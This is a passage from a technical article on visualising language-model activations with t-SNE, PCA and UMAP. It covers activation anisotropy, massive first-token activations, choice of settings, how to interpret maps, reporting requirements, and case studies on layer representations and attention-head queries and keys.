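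A simple model shows what these numbers mean. Suppose each activation is the sum of a common vector $m$ and an individual part $e_i$, and the individual parts are perpendicular to $m$ and to one another and have equal length. Then

$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|e\|^2}.$$

The common vector is 1.2 times as long as an individual part at a cosine of 0.6, and about ten times as long at 0.99. Averaging over tokens has the same effect as lengthening the common vector, because the individual parts partly cancel. If those parts were independent, averaging 60 tokens per text would raise a cosine of 0.6 between single tokens to about 0.99 between averages. Real tokens in a text are less independent than that, but *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites a figure of about 0.99 for averaged activations from BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions.

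The common vector affects a t-SNE map only with cosine distance. When it is long, angles reflect mainly the differences perpendicular to it.

Current models still show the effect, but its size depends on which activations are compared. Holmström and colleagues report average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 for random pairs in representative models from five families, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) uses the last tokens of different prompts, as most t-SNE plots do, and finds about 0.8 in Pythia but only about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral. Results for GPT-2 conflict. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) finds that the output vectors of the small and medium models lie in a narrow cone, while those of the two larger models spread evenly in all directions. Jorgensen used text similar to GPT-2's training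 data and found an average above zero in the residual stream of all four sizes. The average was lower for attention outputs, and for MLP outputs it was noticeable mainly in the penultimate layer. Measuring the average cosine on the activations to be plotted is therefore safer than relying on a published figure.

Activations also have more structure than a single cone. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved shapes. According to Jorgensen's account of their results, the activations of GPT-2 small form two clusters, and the same token can fall into either, depending on its context. In several layers, PCA shows a rolled-up sheet with the earliest positions near the centre. A t-SNE plot of all the tokens in a set of GPT-2 texts may therefore arrange them by position instead of content. Plotting one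 token per text, always at the same position, avoids this.

Cai and colleagues centred each cluster separately and found that the average cosine within each cluster was then close to zero in most layers. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) also centred clusters separately but found GPT-2 still far from isotropic. The results are compatible because an average cosine near zero only shows that the activations have no common direction. They may still vary far more along some directions than others, and this is what affects Euclidean distances.

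### A few dominant coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia into one contribution per coordinate. One to five coordinates dominated the similarity in the later layers of each transformer they tested. When they removed three of the 768 coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

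These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, but setting them to zero in GPT-2's last layer hardly changed the model's predictions. A t-SNE map of that layer could therefore show clear clusters that reflect differences with little effect on the model's output.

One coordinate can dominate the map even if it contributes little to the average distance. Suppose 767 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 10. The large coordinate contributes about 12% of the average squared distance, but its contribution varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 283, compared with 78 for all the others combined. Since t-SNE largely ignores the part of the distance that is the same for every pair, the large coordinate mostly determines which activations are neighbours.

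A high average cosine similarity doesn't reveal this problem. Holmström and colleagues report an average of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but in the layer they examined, it took 3,477 principal components to account for 98% of the variance in OPT's activations and only two in Qwen3's. If the activations included first tokens, those alone could largely explain why Qwen3's count was so low.

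### Very large values at the first token

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few tokens have enormous values in one or two coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median size of a coordinate was 0.2. These values appeared at layer 2, remained almost constant until layer 30, and barely depended on the text. Setting four of them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but replacing them with their averages made almost no difference.

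Massive activations are distinct from coordinates that are large at many tokens, and Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the two in two LLaMA2 models. Massive activations also persist in newer models. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found them at the first token in Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token. They arose at layer 7, and from that layer on, the first token's activation pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

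If a map includes first tokens, they usually form an isolated clump. They have little effect on the rest of a t-SNE map, because each activation's affinities depend mainly on its near neighbours. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* points out that PCA and UMAP are more affected.

The problem is more serious when activations are averaged over tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,600 at the first token adds 52 to that coordinate's average in a 50-token text, but only 26 in a 100-token text. This gap is much larger than ordinary differences between texts, so the map would mostly group the texts by length. Leaving the affected tokens out of the average prevents this.

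Using the last token doesn't always avoid very large activation values either. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break in a text also has them, and in a one-sentence text that full stop is usually the last token. If some of the plotted texts contain an earlier full stop, the map may separate them from the others for this reason alone. In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* (2024) found the large values at the first full stop and not at the first token. Adding a start token moved the large values to the first token. Routinely dropping the first token is therefore not enough. The researcher should sort the activations by vector length and check which tokens have the longest ones.

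### What each remedy discards

| Step | Effect on a t-SNE map with Euclidean distance | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | None | The common vector |
| Standardising | Stops a few coordinates from dominating | Differences in spread between coordinates |
| Removing the top principal components | Removes the largest sources of variation | Any property that lies along them |
| Normalising length | Compares directions only | The length of each activation |
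| Dropping tokens with very large values | Removes isolated clumps | Little, if these tokens barely depend on the text |
| Reducing by PCA first | Speeds up the run but can change neighbours | Whatever varies little |

Centring subtracts the average activation from each activation, which matters only when the researcher then uses cosine distance or normalises length. The average should come from all the groups together, since centring each group separately would remove the difference between their averages.

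Standardising centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several remedies for dominant coordinates by comparing models' word similarities with human ratings. Standardising did best, improving the match everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone usually helped, but not in the last layer of GPT-2, where one to three coordinates still dominated. Removing the top seven principal components also generally helped, except in the last layer of GPT-2.

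These results are a good reason to try standardising, but word similarity is only one criterion. Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, even if a coordinate barely varies and its variation is mostly noise. It also depends on the choice of axes, so a rotated version of the same network would give a different map. If the standard deviations come from the plotted activations, a coordinate that strongly separates the groups will have a large standard deviation, and dividing by it weakens the separation. Estimating the standard deviations from a broad sample of other text reduces this problem.

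Removing the top components is riskier when the inputs come from templates. In the arithmetic example, the difference between addition and multiplication may be the largest source of variation, and removing it would erase the clusters.

Normalising every activation to length 1 makes the squared Euclidean distance between two activations equal to twice their cosine distance. This discards little information from the residual stream, because LayerNorm rescales it anyway. It discards more from attention and MLP outputs, since a longer output changes the residual stream more. A few coordinates can still dominate the distances after normalising.

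PCA is often run before t-SNE to save time, but this is unnecessary for 1,250 activations, which have only about 781,000 pairwise distances. PCA can also discard information about the property being studied. In the models where two components held 98% of the variance, Holmström and colleagues found that information about a text's language lay largely outside those components, so a rule such as "keep 98% of the variance" would have removed most of it. In an informal experiment reported in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) restricted what each layer could add to the residual stream to the largest directions for one text. Llama3-8B needed 1,886 of its 4,096 directions to give that text its original probability. The experiment used only one text and pooled all layers, but it suggests that directions with little variance can still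 affect the model's output.

For the arithmetic strings, a sensible first map would use the residual stream at the equals sign, normalised to length 1, without PCA. A second map with standardised coordinates would show whether the clusters depend on a few coordinates. If the clusters appear on only one map, the researcher can find the coordinates that vary most and check whether they vary with the operator, the numbers or something else.

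## Settings, reading rules and the choice between t-SNE, PCA and UMAP

Much of the detailed guidance on t-SNE settings comes from single-cell biology, where each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity levels of thousands of genes. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) presents a protocol developed on data sets of about 1,700 to two million cells, and measures how well the maps preserve the original neighbourhoods and distances. Activation plots usually have hundreds or a few thousand points, and at that size the protocol is close to the traditional defaults, except that the map starts from PCA instead of random positions.

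### Settings for a first map

The values below match the defaults in recent versions of *TSNE*, the t-SNE implementation in the Python library scikit-learn, except for the random seed, which scikit-learn leaves unset.

| Setting | Value for up to a few thousand activations | How a bad choice shows on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30, if the groups of interest are larger than that | Too low: small clumps everywhere, even in noise. Too high: groups merge |
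| Starting positions | First two principal components, scaled down to a tiny cloud | Random: related clusters land far apart, and the layout changes between runs |
| Learning rate | 200 (50 in scikit-learn) | Too high: a ball of evenly spaced points. Too low: a dense cloud with a few outliers |
| Early exaggeration | 12 for 250 steps | Too weak or short: one cluster breaks into pieces |
| Later exaggeration | None | Left on: tighter clusters and more white space |
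| Steps | 1,000, checked against 2,000 | Too few: pinched or thread-like shapes |
| Random seed | Any fixed number | Unset: nobody can redraw the same map |

Small changes in perplexity rarely matter. On 23,822 mouse brain cells, Kobak and Berens got similar maps with perplexities of 20, 50 and 80. Much larger values make points attract more distant neighbours, which pulls related clusters together but blurs the detail inside them. For large data sets, Kobak and Berens average the affinities computed at two perplexities, 30 and 1% of the number of points. For the 1,250 arithmetic strings, 1% is only 12.5, so a perplexity of 30 is enough.

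The size of the smallest group sets a rough upper limit on perplexity. If a group of 20 texts is plotted with 600 others, each activation in it has only 19 neighbours from its own group. At a perplexity of 30, at least 6% of its affinity must therefore go to other groups. At a perplexity of 100, the minimum is 30%, and the group may no longer appear as a separate cluster.

If an expected cluster doesn't appear, the cause could be the affinities or the placement of the points. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates the two by computing precision and recall scores before drawing a map. Here, precision is the share of an activation's affinity that goes to activations with the same label, and recall measures how many of those same-label activations it is connected to. If precision is low, no map built from those affinities can be expected to separate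 the labels. If both scores are high but the map shows no clusters, the placement is the cause. The scores can also guide the choice of perplexity, but a researcher who picks the value that best fits the labels can no longer treat agreement between label and position as surprising.

Starting positions affect the overall layout more than any other setting. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, sampled 7,000 points from a circle with a little noise. t-SNE drew a knot when it started from random positions and a circle when it started from PCA. The algorithm pulls only close neighbours together, so it can straighten each stretch of a tangled ring but leave the ring as a whole tangled.

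Kobak and Berens prepare a PCA start by dividing the first two principal components by the standard deviation of the first and multiplying by 0.0001. Larger starting values can keep the map from settling. They argue that PCA and random starts both impose an arrangement on the map, but that a random start's arrangement is unrelated to the data. They also found that a PCA start preserved near neighbours as well as a random start did.

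Initializing t-SNE with PCA can still produce a misleading map. In a data set from the mouse retina, small groups of very different cells ended up in the middle of the map because they had too few members to influence the first two components. With activations, a few dominant coordinates or some first tokens with very large values could largely determine those components. Researchers should therefore look at the PCA plot before using it to initialize t-SNE.

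The learning rate sets how far the points move at each step. Kobak and Berens use $n/12$, or 200 if that is larger. The early exaggeration factor is also 12, so multiplying it by a learning rate of $n/12$ gives $n$, close to the limit of $0.9n$ in Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem. According to its documentation, scikit-learn defines the learning rate differently, so a value of 50 there equals 200 in most other software. For 1,250 activations, scikit-learn's automatic setting gives 50, which matches Kobak and Berens's value of 200. Versions before 1.2 used 200 by default, equal to 800 elsewhere, so the same script can produce different maps in different versions.

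Exaggeration after the first 250 steps is useful mainly for data sets well above 100,000 points, where clusters otherwise expand until they touch. For these data sets, Kobak and Berens use a factor of about 4 for the remaining steps. On a map with few points, it would make the groups look more distinct without any change in the activations.

No fixed number of steps is always enough. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows a map of two clusters stopped after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, with clusters that look like lines or even single points. Doubling the number of steps is an easy check, because a finished map should barely change.

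Fixing the seed makes a map repeatable, but it doesn't show whether another seed would give a similar one. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot, which is a single closed loop. At a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five maps looked the same apart from rotation and reflection. Repeated runs hardly differ when they start from a PCA layout, so testing whether a map is stable requires several random starts.

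### What size, distance and shape mean

Wattenberg and colleagues made artificial data with known structure, so they could compare each map with the truth.

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map doesn't show how spread out it is in activation space. "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" plots two groups, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they appear about the same size on the map. This happens because t-SNE adjusts the width of the Gaussian at each point. If French texts form a smaller cluster than German ones, we can't conclude that the model represents French more uniformly.

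Distances between clusters are unreliable. In another example, three groups of 50 points lay so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. The map showed this at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the groups looked equally far apart. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities tested gave a good picture. A PCA start helps, but not enough to make distances on the map trustworthy. In Kobak and Linderman's tests on three data sets, the correlation between distances on the map and in the original space was 0.18 to 0.36 with a random start and 0.28 to 0.66 with a PCA start.

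t-SNE can show clumps in pure noise. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 points drawn from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters. The plot showed dramatic clumps at a perplexity of 2, but an almost even spread of points at 30. Clumps that disappear when the perplexity rises from 5 to 30 therefore deserve little trust, unless reading the texts shows that each clump holds near-duplicates or some other very small group.

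Shapes in a t-SNE plot are sometimes informative. A long, thin cloud in 50 dimensions appeared elongated at high perplexities but broke into clumps at low ones. Two parallel lines of points bowed away from each other in the plot, because t-SNE expands the crowded middle of each line more than its ends. A curve in a t-SNE plot of activations may therefore be a straight line in activation space.

Rings in t-SNE plots are especially easy to misread. Wattenberg and colleagues placed a tight group of 75 points at the centre of another group of 75 that was 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE drew the outer group as a ring around the inner one, although the outer points filled a cloud in the original 50 dimensions. A ring of miscellaneous texts around a compact cluster may only mean that those texts are all about equally far from the cluster.

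The most dependable information in a map is which texts are neighbours, and the researcher can check this by listing each text's nearest neighbours in activation space.

### Reading a series of layers

When t-SNE fits each layer separately, positions in one panel have no relation to positions in the next, so a cluster that moves from left to right hasn't necessarily changed. The scale of each panel is also arbitrary, so a wider gap doesn't show that a difference has grown. Readers can still compare which texts share a cluster at each layer and whether the colours are separate or mixed.

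Using one layer's map as the starting positions for the next makes the panels easier to follow. Kobak and Berens aligned maps of an older and a newer cell data set in a similar way. Activations are simpler to align because the same texts appear at every layer. But the inherited arrangement can make the layers look more continuous than they are. Another option is to plot all layers on one map, but the points would probably group by layer first.

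Shao, Wang and Fang drew such a series for *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (September 2026). They took reasoning problems from four English data sets, had GPT-4 translate them into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and recorded the activation at the last token. For each data set, they made a panel for every layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers), using t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. With all three methods, the activations grouped by language near the first and last layers and mixed in between.

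Shao and colleagues interpret the middle layers as working on largely language-independent content. In their reading, the first three layers of Qwen2 turn text into abstract content and the last two turn it back into text. Their measurements in activation space support this interpretation better than the maps alone do. They compared the cosine similarity of the same question in two languages with that of different questions in one language. In Llama-3, the similarity between matching Chinese and English questions from one data set rose from 0.58 at the first layer to 0.85 at the thirteenth, then fell to 0.36 at the last. Different questions in the same language became less similar in the middle layers and more similar again towards the end.

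The clusters at the early layers may reflect only different final tokens, such as a Chinese question mark and an English one. Shao and colleagues suspect that tokenisation affects their similarity values at the first layers. Different final tokens wouldn't explain why the languages mix and then separate again.

Mixed colours also don't show that the model has discarded the language. Suppose the difference between two languages shifts activations by 20 units at two layers. At the first, everything else about the texts varies with a standard deviation of 1 along each of 768 axes, and the map would show two clear clusters. At the second, the standard deviation is 5. The ratio of shift to spread is now 4, as in the earlier artificial example, so the colours would mostly mix even though a classifier could still identify the language almost every time. The middle panels are therefore evidence that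 language no longer dominates the distances, but a probe would be needed to test whether the activations still encode it.

A researcher could check Shao and colleagues' interpretation on the map by drawing lines between translations of the same question. The lines should be short if the middle layers represent content, but would run across the whole panel if the languages mix for some other reason.

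### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP compared

A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve everything about a set of activations. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimates that activations in six small models vary along a number of dimensions equal to 1–3% of the coordinates. For a model with 768 coordinates, that is about 8 to 23 dimensions, still more than a plot can show. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each lose different information.

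| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves best | The largest sources of variation | Near neighbours | Near neighbours |
| Meaning of the axes | Each is a direction in activation space | None | None |
| New points | The same projection applies | Only by approximate placement | The software can place them |
| Stability | Same result each time, apart from mirror images | Depends on start and settings | Depends on start, settings and random sampling |

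Kobak and Berens illustrate the trade-off with 15,500 artificial points in 15 groups, which belonged to three larger families. On average, a t-SNE map from a random start kept 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA kept almost none. PCA preserved large-scale structure better, with a correlation of 0.85 between distances on the plot and in the original space, compared with 0.51 for t-SNE. The PCA plot showed the three families but not the groups inside them.

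Of the three methods, only PCA has meaningful axes. A point's coordinate on each axis is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so if two groups separate along the first component, that component is a candidate direction to test. Researchers can apply the same weights to activations from new texts to check whether a pattern holds there. However, a property that accounts for little variance may not appear until the fifth component, or even the fiftieth.

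t-SNE produces positions for the activations it was given and no formula for others. Kobak and Berens place a new point at the median position of its ten nearest neighbours among the points already on the map. Every new point then lands among the old ones, even if it resembles none of them. For a fresh set of texts it is safer to draw a new map.

UMAP builds a graph of near neighbours and arranges the points by attraction and repulsion, much as t-SNE does. Its main settings are the number of neighbours, which corresponds to perplexity in t-SNE, and a minimum distance that controls how tightly points pack. Users often prefer UMAP because they believe it preserves the overall layout better. Kobak and Linderman traced this belief to a benchmark by Becht and colleagues that compared UMAP from an informative start with t-SNE from a random one. Kobak and Linderman repeated the benchmark using both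 kinds of start for each method. The table gives the range of results over three data sets. Layout reproducibility is the correlation between points' positions on a map of a random subsample and their positions on the full map.

| Method and start | Correlation of distances | Layout reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18–0.36 | 0.06–0.33 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14–0.41 | 0.21–0.24 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28–0.66 | 0.92–0.98 |
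| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30–0.70 | 0.49–0.98 |

By default, UMAP starts from the output of Laplacian eigenmaps, an older mapping method based on the neighbour graph. The start explains most of the difference between UMAP and t-SNE, and neither is clearly better when both have a good one. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024) likewise treats the default start as UMAP's main advantage. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) gives an example of a bad start, in which UMAP began from random positions and split a single type of immune cell into two groups on opposite sides of the map, although the groups shared many neighbours.

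The remaining visible difference is that UMAP draws denser clusters with more white space. Kobak and Berens found that t-SNE with an exaggeration of about 4 produces a similar picture, so the extra white space isn't evidence of better separation.

A good routine is to draw a PCA plot of the activations first and a t-SNE map second. If both show the same groups, the groups are unlikely to be an artefact of t-SNE. Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP is weaker evidence because the two methods are so similar. None of these comparisons can reveal a fault in the activations, since all three methods receive the same ones.

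### Three patterns in GPT-2 and LLaMA, and whether t-SNE would show them

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo used PCA and UMAP in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025, revised 2026). They chose UMAP over t-SNE because they thought it preserved global relationships better, but Kobak and Linderman's results don't support that reason. They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA-7B, all from books published before 1919. The paper names GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11 as in GPT-2 small, so it is unclear which model the figures show.

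The main finding is that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy different regions across the middle blocks of both models. The separation appears with PCA, whether or not the vectors are first scaled to length 1, and with UMAP using cosine distance. The UMAP map was fitted on 100,000 random activations, and 500,000 others were then placed on it.

t-SNE would very probably keep attention and MLP points apart too, since near neighbours would mostly come from the same component. It might also give each layer's attention output a cluster of its own and scatter these clusters among the MLP clusters. The broader pattern, with all the attention outputs on one side, concerns the overall layout, and PCA is better evidence for that. The researcher would also have to plot a sample, because the middle blocks of LLaMA alone supplied 5.8 million activations.

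Ning and colleagues also tested the stability of their UMAP maps. The separation appeared in every run, but in some LLaMA runs a few distant outliers squeezed all the other points into a small area. In one run, they traced outliers to two passages. One outlier was the MLP output at a full stop in a recipe for Russian pancakes, and 137 others were attention outputs, almost all at a vertical bar. The two kinds were at nearly the same spot on the map, although the cosine similarity between an example of each was only about 0.08. Fitting on 500,000 activations instead of 100,000 produced extreme outliers almost every time, and a day of adjusting the settings didn't eliminate them.

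The second pattern is that first-position activations in the middle layers are very long, which Sun and colleagues had already described. Ning and colleagues measured this by averaging vector lengths at each position, without any map. They then fed every vocabulary token to each model as the first token, and in LLaMA the vast majority produced very long activations. First tokens usually form a clump on a t-SNE map, but the map would not show that length was the reason. A plot of length against position is simpler and shows the difference directly.

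The third pattern is the helix formed by GPT-2's position vectors. Ning and colleagues averaged activations over passages and middle layers to get one vector per position, then scaled each vector to length 1. They reduced the vectors to six dimensions with PCA and plotted all 15 pairs of dimensions. Every pair showed a clear, regular pattern. For LLaMA, which has no position vectors, the first few components showed a tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud, and the later components showed no regular pattern. Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from LLaMA's way of encoding position or from later tokens having more text to draw on.

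t-SNE would probably turn GPT-2's helix into a string of points in the right order, possibly bent, broken or knotted. The coils would be lost. If neighbouring positions are much closer together than successive turns of the helix, each activation gives nearly all its affinity to the positions just before and after it, exactly as it would on a straight line. At a higher perplexity the affinities could reach the next turn, but the map would then pull the turns together and still not draw a helix. Ning and colleagues avoided UMAP here because it doesn't preserve geometric shapes, and the same objection applies to t-SNE.

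### What a published plot must report

"We used t-SNE with default settings" isn't enough to repeat a plot. The default in TorchDR's *TSNE*, another Python implementation, is 2,000 steps instead of scikit-learn's 1,000, and defaults also change between versions. The appendix with Shao and colleagues' maps gives no perplexity, seed or starting positions, so a reader can repeat the experiment but not the figures. A complete description covers:

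- the exact model, the texts or the script that generates them, and the number of points in each group
- the layer, the component, and the token position or method of averaging
- any tokens or texts left out, with the reason
- the preparation of the activations (centring, standardising, scaling to length 1, PCA) and the distance measure
- the software and its version
- the perplexity, starting positions, learning rate, exaggeration, number of steps and seed
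- the other layers, settings and colourings tried before choosing this plot

For the arithmetic strings, most of this fits in a caption: "GPT-2 small, residual stream after block 6 at the equals sign; 625 addition and 625 multiplication strings, none excluded; activations scaled to length 1, no PCA reduction, Euclidean distance; scikit-learn 1.5, perplexity 30, PCA start, learning rate 50, early exaggeration 12, 1,000 steps, seed 0." The script and the list of other plots can go in an appendix.

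Kobak and Berens set a good example by listing their settings down to the momentum and the seed, and by mentioning that they rotated and flipped one map to make it look better. Rotating and flipping are harmless because they leave all distances on the map unchanged, but stretching one axis distorts them. Publishing the activations and the final map coordinates as well lets readers recolour the points and look up the texts behind them, even if a later software version produces a different map.

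## Two earlier uses: word representations across layers and attention heads

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used t-SNE to illustrate measurements of how activations change from layer to layer. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, used it to search attention heads for patterns they had not thought to measure. Both groups worked with small models and compared their plots with quantities computed from the full vectors.

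### Three models with different training objectives

Voita and colleagues wanted to know how a model's training objective affects what its activations retain. They trained three transformers themselves:

- A translation model learned to turn English sentences into German. They studied only its encoder, the half that reads the English.
- A left-to-right language model learned to predict each token from the tokens before it.
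- A masked language model learned to recover 15% of the tokens in each sentence, using the words on both sides. During training, a mask token replaced 80% of the selected tokens, a random token replaced 10%, and the rest stayed as they were. BERT uses the same scheme.

The encoder and the two language models each had six layers, eight attention heads per layer and 512 numbers per token. They started with the same weights and trained on the same English text, which came from 5.8 million sentence pairs in the WMT 2017 news translation data. Voita and colleagues got the same findings with English-French data, other amounts of text and other random initial weights. The original GPT-1 has twice as many layers and is a different model from the left-to-right one here, which Jorgensen describes as GPT-1.

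With everything else held fixed, differences between the three models should come from the training objective. The objective also determines how much of the sentence each model can use, since a left-to-right model has no access to later words.

Voita and colleagues expected the training objective to matter because an activation both helps the model predict the output at its own position and supplies information used at other positions. At the last layer of the left-to-right model, the activation for "is" is used to predict the next word, so information about the current word has become less useful. The translation encoder doesn't predict anything directly, and the decoder may still need the identity of the word it is translating.

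### Measuring what each layer keeps

To measure how much an activation reveals about its token, Voita and colleagues collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens. They sorted the activations at each layer into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. These clusters are in activation space, not on a map, and hold 500 activations on average. The mutual information between the token $T$ and the cluster $C$ is

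$$I(T;C) = H(T) - H(T \mid C),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the token before we know the cluster and $H(T \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose there are only four tokens, "is", "are", "was" and "were", and all are equally common. We then start with 2 bits of uncertainty. If each cluster contains only one of the words, the mutual information is 2 bits. If each cluster contains two words in equal numbers, it is 1 bit, and if every cluster contains all four equally, it is 0.

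Mutual information with the input token fell from layer to layer in the left-to-right model, and less sharply in the translation model. In the masked model it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues interpret this as a stage of gathering context followed by a stage of reconstructing the token, and suggest that the recovered information came from other tokens in the sentence.

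They also measured mutual information with the token each language model had to predict. For the masked model, they used only positions where a random token had replaced the original, so that input and output differed. In both language models, information about the input fell while information about the output rose.

Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample of high-dimensional vectors, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge, so they checked the results in other ways, including by counting nearest neighbours. They randomly chose 100 of the 5,000 most common words and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. To make the test difficult, they added, for each word, 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens whose initial vectors were closest to its own. They then measured what share of an activation's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. This share would be about 10% if the layer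 had mixed the words completely. The results followed nearly the same pattern as the mutual information estimates.

Both measurements depend on distances, so, like a t-SNE map, they can miss a property that a probe could still detect. The masked model's recovery could therefore mean that the upper layers enlarged a difference that was never lost. Voita and colleagues say they are asking how important a property is for defining a representation, and the neighbour counts measure that well. Their stronger claim, that the left-to-right model loses information about the past, needs more evidence.

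Some of that evidence comes from canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear relations between two sets of vectors and depends less on which differences dominate the distances. It showed that the translation encoder changed its activations less with each successive layer, while the changes in the two language models didn't shrink steadily. Models with different objectives also differed much more than models with the same objective and different initial weights. These results support the idea that the objective shapes the computation, but they don't show which information a layer discards.

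### What the t-SNE panels add

Voita and colleagues drew three sets of t-SNE panels, with layers ordered from left to right. A companion article, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, introduces them as illustrations. Each set has a corresponding measurement in activation space.

| Points | Colour | What the panels show | Nearest neighbours in activation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is", "are", "was", "were" | Word | The words mix in the left-to-right model and, to a lesser extent, in the translation model, but are distinct in the masked model's upper layers | The masked model best preserves word identity |
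| "it" | Position in the sentence | An ordering by position is still noticeable in the translation model's last layer | The translation model's neighbours stay closest in position |
| "is" | Grammatical tag | Clusters by tag persist in the translation model's upper layers and blur slightly in the masked model's | Agreement on the tag declines in the masked model's upper layers |

Nearest-neighbour counts suit these panels because t-SNE preserves near neighbours best. They also measure how mixed the colours are, instead of leaving readers to judge by eye, and average the result over many words rather than the few on the map.

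The panels for the four verbs show how the representations of masked tokens change across layers, which the averages don't. For the masked model's panels, Voita and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens, as in training. In the first layer, the masked tokens formed a separate cluster, away from all four verbs. This is unsurprising, because every mask token starts with the same vector apart from its position, and the model has had little chance to use the context. In later layers, the masked tokens separated according to the words they stood for. This separation shows the model doing its main task, which is to work out the missing verb from the rest of the sentence.

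The panels for "it" show a single word, so differences between words can't explain any of the structure. In the corresponding measurement, Voita and colleagues compared the sentence position of each occurrence of a word with the positions of its five nearest neighbours. These positions became less similar in higher layers, especially in the two language models. Position is probably more useful for translation than for predicting a single token.

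The grammatical tags in the third set of panels come from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which a tag records what a word combines with on its left and right. In "she is a doctor", "is" takes a noun phrase on each side, while in "she is sleeping" it takes a verb form on its right. An automatic tagger assigned the tags, so some points may have the wrong colour.

A left-to-right model can't determine the full tag when it reaches "is", because part of the tag depends on later words. Mixed colours in its panels therefore don't show that the model doesn't encode grammar. To account for this, Voita and colleagues split each tag into a part about earlier words and a part about later ones. In the left-to-right model, neighbours' agreement on the earlier part rose and then fell across layers, while agreement on the later part grew. Colouring the map by the full tag hides this pattern because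 each colour combines the two parts.

### Mapping queries and keys together

Other tools had applied t-SNE to the activations that pass from layer to layer. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022), for instance, drew a separate map for each layer of a model that takes both text and images. Yeh and colleagues knew of no systematic attempt to map the query and key vectors inside attention heads. Their team included Viégas and Wattenberg, who co-wrote *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*.

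An attention head multiplies a token's activation by one learned matrix to get a query $q$ and by another to get a key $k$. In the models Yeh and colleagues studied, each has 64 numbers. The attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64}}}.$$

A larger dot product between a query and a key means more attention. Yeh and colleagues put both kinds of vector on one map, hoping that queries would land near the keys they attend to. For language models, each map shows the queries and keys from 200 sentences, about 10,000 points in total. BERT and GPT-2 small have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a full view of either model has 144 small maps. Users can switch between t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

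Distance and dot product are related by

$$\|q - k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\, q \cdot k.$$

If all keys have the same length, the key nearest to a query also has the largest dot product with it. If the lengths vary, a long key can receive a lot of attention from a query that is far away. The problem is worse when keys are much longer than queries. For a query of length 1 and keys of length 9 to 11, $\|k\|^2$ ranges from 81 to 121, while $2\,q \cdot k$ typically varies by only a few units if the directions are random. The distances then reflect the lengths of the keys more than attention.

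Yeh and colleagues found two ways to change the vectors that bring distance and attention closer together without altering the attention itself.

### Why shifting keys or rescaling leaves attention unchanged

Suppose we add the same vector $v$ to every key in a head. The dot product with a query becomes $q_i \cdot (k_j + v) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot v$. The extra term depends on the query but not on the key, so it cancels:

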